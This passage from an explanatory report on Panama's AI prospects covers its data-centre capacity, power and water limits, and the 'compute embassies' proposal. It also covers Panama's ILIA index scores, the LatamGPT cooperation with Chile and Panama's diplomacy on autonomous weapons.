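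### What the data centres can do

The Panama Digital Gateway is a partnership between Trans Ocean Network and Sparkle, an Italian operator of international networks. They designed it as a landing site for new cables and a place for telecom and internet companies to connect to one another, according to Converge Digest's *Sparkle to build Panama Digital Gateway*. It can hold up to 650 racks, the cabinets that hold servers, with up to 3.5 MW of power.

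That works out to about 5.4 kilowatts per rack, which is normal for network equipment and ordinary business servers. A single rack of 72 recent Nvidia AI chips draws around 130 kilowatts. With no other customers, the whole site could power at most about 27 of those racks, or roughly 1,900 chips, and fewer once cooling is included.

For comparison, the largest AI data centre in operation, Elon Musk's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had an estimated 946 MW of computing power capacity in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's ranking. That is about 270 times the size of the Panama Digital Gateway.

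A thousand AI chips would be a big improvement for a country without high-performance computing and could run many government services, so Panama doesn't need anything like Colossus 2. IFX, a regional cloud and network company, and the telecom operator Tigo have also invested in data centres in Panama, which can host banks' records or company websites. All of this is useful local infrastructure, but an international computing hub would need foreign customers who choose to run large workloads in Panama even though they could go elsewhere. There is little evidence of such customers so far.

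### Electricity is a bigger problem than cooling water

Panama's peak electricity demand is roughly 2,000 MW. A site the size of Colossus 2 would raise that by nearly half, which rules it out for the foreseeable future. A 100 MW data centre would add about 5%. The grid could probably manage that with planning, but the site would run day and night, including in the months when hydropower output is lowest.

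Hydropower is Panama's largest source of electricity, which makes the power supply vulnerable to drought. On 25 August 2026 the cabinet declared a national emergency over El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that tends to bring drought to Panama. Gaceta Oficial's *No. 30603 D* (2026) includes a forecast of low rainfall from October 2026 to March 2027, with effects lasting until May. The cabinet warned of low reservoirs, including Bayano, and of possible harm to power generation and ship traffic, and authorised up to $80 million in emergency contracts.

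Panama can burn imported gas when the reservoirs are low, and it can build more solar and wind power, which both do well in the dry season. Solar would need batteries or gas to cover the night. These options cost money, and a data centre company comparing countries will look closely at the price and reliability of power.

Households could also pay more. In the first half of 2026, the state spent $43.8 million compensating electricity distributors for discounts to small customers, up from $38.0 million a year earlier. If big new users pushed up the price of power, either this subsidy or people's bills would rise.

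Water for cooling seems the more obvious conflict, because the canal's locks use fresh water. A ship passing through the original locks uses about 200 million litres, and the canal's lakes also supply drinking water to around half of Panama's people. In the drought of 2023–24, the canal authority cut daily passages from about 36 to as few as 22.

But a data centre would use far less water than the canal does. An average data centre evaporates about 1.8 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. A 100 MW site uses 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day, so it would need about 4.3 million litres a day, or about 2% of what one ship uses. Even Colossus 2 at full power would need only a fifth of what one ship uses. The canal could spare that in most years, but a town with unreliable tap water might not be able to, so it matters which water supply a data centre uses. Sealed cooling systems need much less water,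 but in a hot climate they generally need more electricity, and drought can also reduce the power supply.

### Rivals and skills

Google's announcement benefits the Dominican Republic more than Panama. Alisios, Canoa, OlaLuz and a new branch of the Firmina cable will land there, while only Alisios will land in Panama. TelecomTV concludes that the plans make the Dominican Republic a key transport hub. But Google didn't announce a cloud region there either, so the country faces the same difficulty as Panama.

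Chile is a stronger competitor for computing. It already has a Google Cloud region, a good fibre network and plenty of renewable energy, according to TechSpot's *Google to build three new subsea cables* (2026). Google is also backing Humboldt, a cable from Chile to Australia. Uruguay has signed a $5.7 billion agreement for a data-centre park, Inversor Latam reported in 2026. Both countries are much farther from the United States than Panama, which again suggests that data-centre investors care more about power and land than about a few dozen milliseconds of delay.

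Panama does have a chance to host content for its neighbours. El Salvador has no submarine cable and reaches the internet entirely over land. Its regulator has chosen Liberty Networks to build a cable of about 1,800 km to Panama, according to Converge Digest's *El Salvador plans subsea cable to Panama*. Once Salvadoran internet providers can reach Panama directly, they will have a reason to fetch popular videos and software from servers there. Cables do attract this kind of business, though it is small compared with AI.

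A shortage of skilled workers is also a limit, although less so for data centres, which employ few people once they are running and whose owners can bring in specialists. Companies that build and sell AI services need many more engineers, whom the National AI Strategy describes as scarce. Without those engineers, Panama could host foreign-owned machines and earn little beyond rent, local wages and some tax.

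### The strategy's computing plan

Van Hentenryck and Brown take the physical limits fairly seriously: they propose a strategy of expanding computing in stages, directing large facilities to designated zones and adding safeguards on water use.

Demand in Panama is uncertain, and an empty 100 MW data centre would be an expensive mistake. It would be better to start with a few megawatts for universities and public services, then add more as customers sign contracts and power plants come into service. Panama could use zones to place data centres near strong power lines and away from stressed water supplies. Zones would not add any electricity, though, and the plan would need a rule for who cuts their electricity use in a drought. In return for cheaper power, a data centre operator could agree to use less when reservoirs fall. This would be much easier for a company training a model, which can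 pause the work for a few hours, than for one running a hospital's records.

The more unusual proposal is "compute embassies", where other governments would keep data and run computing in Panama. It resembles Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg, which stores copies of essential state records. A 2017 agreement protects the site much as diplomatic law protects an embassy, so Luxembourg's authorities cannot enter at will and take the servers.

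Hosting backups suits Panama better than competing for giant AI sites. Small Caribbean and Central American states could use a safe place for their backups, the power demand would be modest, and Panama lies south of the usual path of hurricanes. Panama does have earthquakes, and Panamá América reported in October 2026 that about 40 schools were due for demolition after one, so a government would probably want copies in another country too.

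The law may be the hardest part. Foreign governments would want a treaty guaranteeing that Panamanian courts and police could not seize their data, and the Assembly would have to approve it. They would also want to know which AI rules applied inside the site, and Panama would find that difficult to promise while Bill 588 is unfinished. The cables would be an advantage, because a government recovering from a disaster at home needs more than one route to its files.

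## Where does Panama stand in regional AI rankings and international talks?

Panama ranks 11th of 20 countries in the 2026 edition of the Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA), with 39.3 points out of 100 against a regional average of 44.5. Panamanians use AI a lot, but the country has few specialists, little research and weak AI institutions. Internationally, it mostly joins positions that other governments have organised. It did more than this on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human action once activated.

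### How the index works

Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, produces ILIA with ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for the region. More than 100 sub-indicators, such as broadband speed and certified data centres, feed into three dimensions, according to ECLAC's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index ILIA 2025* (2025):

- enabling factors: infrastructure, data and human talent
- research, development and adoption
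- governance: strategy and institutions, international links, and regulation

Each dimension has a score out of 100. The published scores fit weights of 40%, 35% and 25%, in that order. For Panama in 2025:

0.40 × 45.39 + 0.35 × 35.20 + 0.25 × 33.89 = 38.95

The same weights reproduce the 2025 totals for Mexico and Paraguay. Chile leads the ranking, which its own AI centre produces, but ECLAC's part in the work offers some protection against bias.

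### Has Panama improved since 2023?

| Edition | Panama's score | Regional average | Gap | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 24.66 | 42.6 | 17.9 | 9th of 12 |
| 2024 | 37.48, later revised to 35.23 | 42.08 | 4.6 (before the revision) | 10th of 19 |
| 2025 | 38.95 | 42.98 | 4.0 | 11th of 19 |
| 2026 | 39.3 | 44.5 | 5.2 | 11th of 20 |

The 2023 figures come from Aniorté, in *Assessing the AI ecosystem*. He directs INDICATIC, a Panamanian public research institute for information technology.

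The big jump in Panama's ILIA score in 2024 was largely due to changes in measurement. The 2023 total was a simple average of the three dimensions, and applying the later weights to the same scores raises it two points, to 26.6. ILIA's *Panamá* (2024) reports that the talent score doubled, from 16.12 to 33.74, after the index added indicators for science and engineering degrees and early AI education. The score for international links rose from 0 to 50 when the index began counting the international agreements a country had signed.

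Panama's fall from ninth place to tenth is also misleading, because the ranking grew from 12 countries to 19 and the number of countries below Panama rose from three to nine.

Soto, Durán and colleagues (2026) warn in *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* that the 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable. Panama scored below the regional average for data protection in 2024 and got full marks in 2025, although its data protection law dates from 2019 and the law's decree from 2021. Its score for AI regulation fell from 100 to 50, though Panama had no AI law in either year. In software development it dropped from 3rd to 18th, which is too large a fall for one year to reflect a real decline in its programmers' skills.

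The 2026 edition changed the index again, adding Trinidad and Tobago, a measure of whether people can afford paid AI tools, and broader measures of computing capacity and professional skills, according to TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026). So Panama's gain of about a third of a point means very little. The last three editions do support the rougher conclusion that Panama has stayed near the middle of the ranking, four or five points below the average.

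### What pulls the score down

Panama's biggest weakness in 2026 is governance, where it scores 11.4 points below the regional average, according to La Prensa's *Inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026). It is 6.1 points below average in research, development and adoption. If the weights are unchanged, those two dimensions account for nearly all of Panama's overall 5.2-point gap, and its score for enabling factors would be about half a point below average, after being 1.6 points above it in 2025.

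The 2025 edition has the most detailed breakdown:

| Part of the index, 2025 | Panama | Regional average | Panama's rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure | 50.99 | 45.95 | 7 |
| Data | 52.59 | 47.73 | 9 |
| Human talent | 30.99 | 37.32 | 12 |
| Research | 34.66 | 35.80 | 8 |
| Innovation and development | 20.36 | 31.13 | 17 |
| Adoption | 50.77 | 50.29 | 9 |
| Vision and institutions | 1.39 | 37.51 | 11 |
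| International links | 75.00 | 64.47 | 5 |
| Regulation | 60.64 | 53.06 | 9 |

Panama scored just 1.39 because it had no AI strategy, no dedicated institution and no formal way for the public to take part. As a result, it got almost nothing for vision and institutions, which make up half of the governance score.

This is also the easiest part to improve. Calculated from the published scores, the AI strategy indicator alone is worth about 6% of the index. Full marks on it would have added roughly six points to Panama's 2025 total and put the country above the regional average. The cabinet approved the National AI Strategy only ten weeks before the 2026 edition launched on 20 October, so that edition probably did not give it full credit. If Panama rises several places in 2027, the most likely reason will be that it now has a strategy document, and the rise would not prove that the strategy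 is working.

Like most countries in the region, Panama has no budget for its strategy. La Prensa reports that about 85% of the 20 countries have a strategy in force or in preparation, but only Brazil and Colombia have national budgets for theirs.

Talent is a more persistent problem. Panama scores 22.6 for talent in 2026 and ranks 16th in professional AI training, according to Newsroom Panama's *How Prepared is Panama to Harness the Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It has no specialised AI doctorate, while 14 of the 20 countries have at least one. According to the index, Panama has only one AI research centre and scores 23.4 for research, against a regional average of 36.2.

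That research score was 34.66 a year earlier. Some of the fall may be real, but Panama has so few AI researchers that a handful of people moving abroad or publishing less could noticeably change the score. The 2024 edition described the community as too small to support firm conclusions. It also found that a growing number of authors had left to publish elsewhere, most often in the United States.

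### Heavy users, few builders

Panama does best in ordinary use of AI. Soto and colleagues found that in 2025 its internet users made 4.3 visits each to AI websites, against a regional average of 3.1. They spent an average of 14 cents each on AI apps, the highest in the region. They also visited sites for developers more often than average, although Panama has relatively few software developers. In 2026, 20.3% of people aged 15 to 64 were active users of generative AI, which writes text or makes images.

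Companies and government do much worse. In the 2025 edition Panama ranked 18th for adoption in industry and 15th for adoption in government.

The industry figure is an imperfect measure of AI use because it depends heavily on high-tech jobs and on medium- and high-tech manufacturing. In a service economy like Panama's, a bank that checked every payment with AI would barely affect such a score, though an electronics factory could raise it without using any AI. The 2026 results are consistent with this, as Panama ranks last in the region for the sophistication of what it produces but 11th for AI adoption by businesses.

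Infrastructure is a relative strength for Panama, and the submarine cables contribute to it. Average fixed broadband speed is 197 megabits per second, the fifth highest in the region. Panama ranks second for certified data centres, with 2.41 per million inhabitants. That is only around 11 centres, and certification does not mean that a centre has chips suitable for AI. Brazil has 87.7% of the region's graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems.

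### The regional summits

Panama gets full marks in the 2025 index for taking part in international organisations, as do most of its neighbours, and the regional average is 92.11. It scores 50 for helping to set technical standards, which is harder, against an average of 36.84. Because nearly every country in the region takes part, the participation score is little help in identifying which ones shape the outcome.

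The same caution applies to the region's ministerial summits on AI ethics. Chile hosted the first in Santiago in October 2023 with UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency) and CAF (a regional development bank). The resulting Santiago Declaration supported AI that respects human rights and set up a working group to prepare a regional intergovernmental council on AI. The second, hosted by Uruguay in Montevideo in October 2024, produced another declaration and a roadmap for joint work.

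Neither declaration is a treaty. A government that signs one promises to cooperate, but no court can enforce the promise and there is no penalty for doing nothing. Panama rose in the 2024 index partly because of international agreements it had signed, but ILIA does not name them, so it is unclear whether the Santiago Declaration was among them.

### The agreement with Chile

Panama's SENACYT and Chile's science ministry signed an AI cooperation agreement in early 2026, according to the February news report from Panama's transparency authority (ANTAI, *Informe mensual de noticias*, 2026). The agreement is meant to help develop AI for education, health, public administration and social development.

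Under the agreement, Panama also joins LatamGPT, a regional project to build a language model from Latin American data. CENIA, the centre that produces the index, leads the project. It suits Panama fairly well because the National AI Strategy rules out competing to train large models and lists foreign alliances among its aims. Joining means Panama can influence a shared model without funding one alone.

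Panama's most useful contribution to LatamGPT would probably be data. Few countries in the region have laws that let developers copy texts freely to train a model, so LatamGPT's developers relied on agreements with the organisations that held the data. This limits how much they can collect, TeleSemana reports. Panama could offer laws, court rulings, school materials and public health guidance, which would make the model better at answering questions about the country. So far, Panama has signed an agreement and joined the project, but ANTAI does not mention any sum of money, number of researchers or dataset that Panama has promised.

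### Panama's position on autonomous weapons

Panama has taken a clearer position on autonomous weapons. It first called for a ban in December 2016, and in February 2023 it joined more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states in the Belén Communiqué, which came out of a conference in Costa Rica. These governments agreed to push for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty with prohibitions and regulations, and stressed the need for meaningful human control.

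Later that year Panama was one of 14 sponsors of a draft protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN agreement that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The draft would ban autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, and would regulate other autonomous weapons. Meaningful control generally requires a commander to understand how the weapon will behave, limit where and for how long it operates, and be able to stop it.

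Under a rule like this, an officer might lawfully send a radar-seeking drone over a small area of open sea for 20 minutes, knowing that only warships are there. Releasing it over a city for two days to attack whatever matches its stored patterns would be very hard to reconcile with human control.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that a machine cannot be responsible for an unlawful killing, and that shared limits are easier to agree on before these weapons become common. Checking compliance would be difficult, since a software update can turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one. The main objection is that the countries most able to build these weapons could refuse to join, so the treaty would mostly bind states that would never have had them. This objection is serious but not decisive, because the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines made them less acceptable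 even though the United States, Russia and China stayed out.

Panama is one of the states that would give up nothing, because it dissolved its army in 1990 and banned having one in its constitution in 1994. Its support is therefore easy to give, but nobody can suspect it of protecting a weapons programme of its own. Costa Rica, which has no army either, went further by organising the conference at which Panama and the others signed. Sponsoring the draft protocol, as Panama did, is a smaller step than leading but a larger one than signing, because sponsors put their names to detailed wording that other governments can attack.

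The UN General Assembly has also addressed the subject in resolutions led by Austria. The first passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4. Another passed a year later by 166 to 3 and set up consultations in New York open to all UN members. Because the majorities were so large, one country's vote in favour is weak evidence of its influence.

The talks under the weapons convention are harder because they work by consensus, so Russia, which opposes a new treaty, can block an agreement that nearly everyone else wants. The convention's expert group had a mandate to draw up the elements of a possible agreement and report to the review conference in November 2026. The convention's members would then have to agree, again by consensus, to turn those elements into a protocol. A treaty negotiated through the General Assembly could go ahead without Russia but would not bind it.
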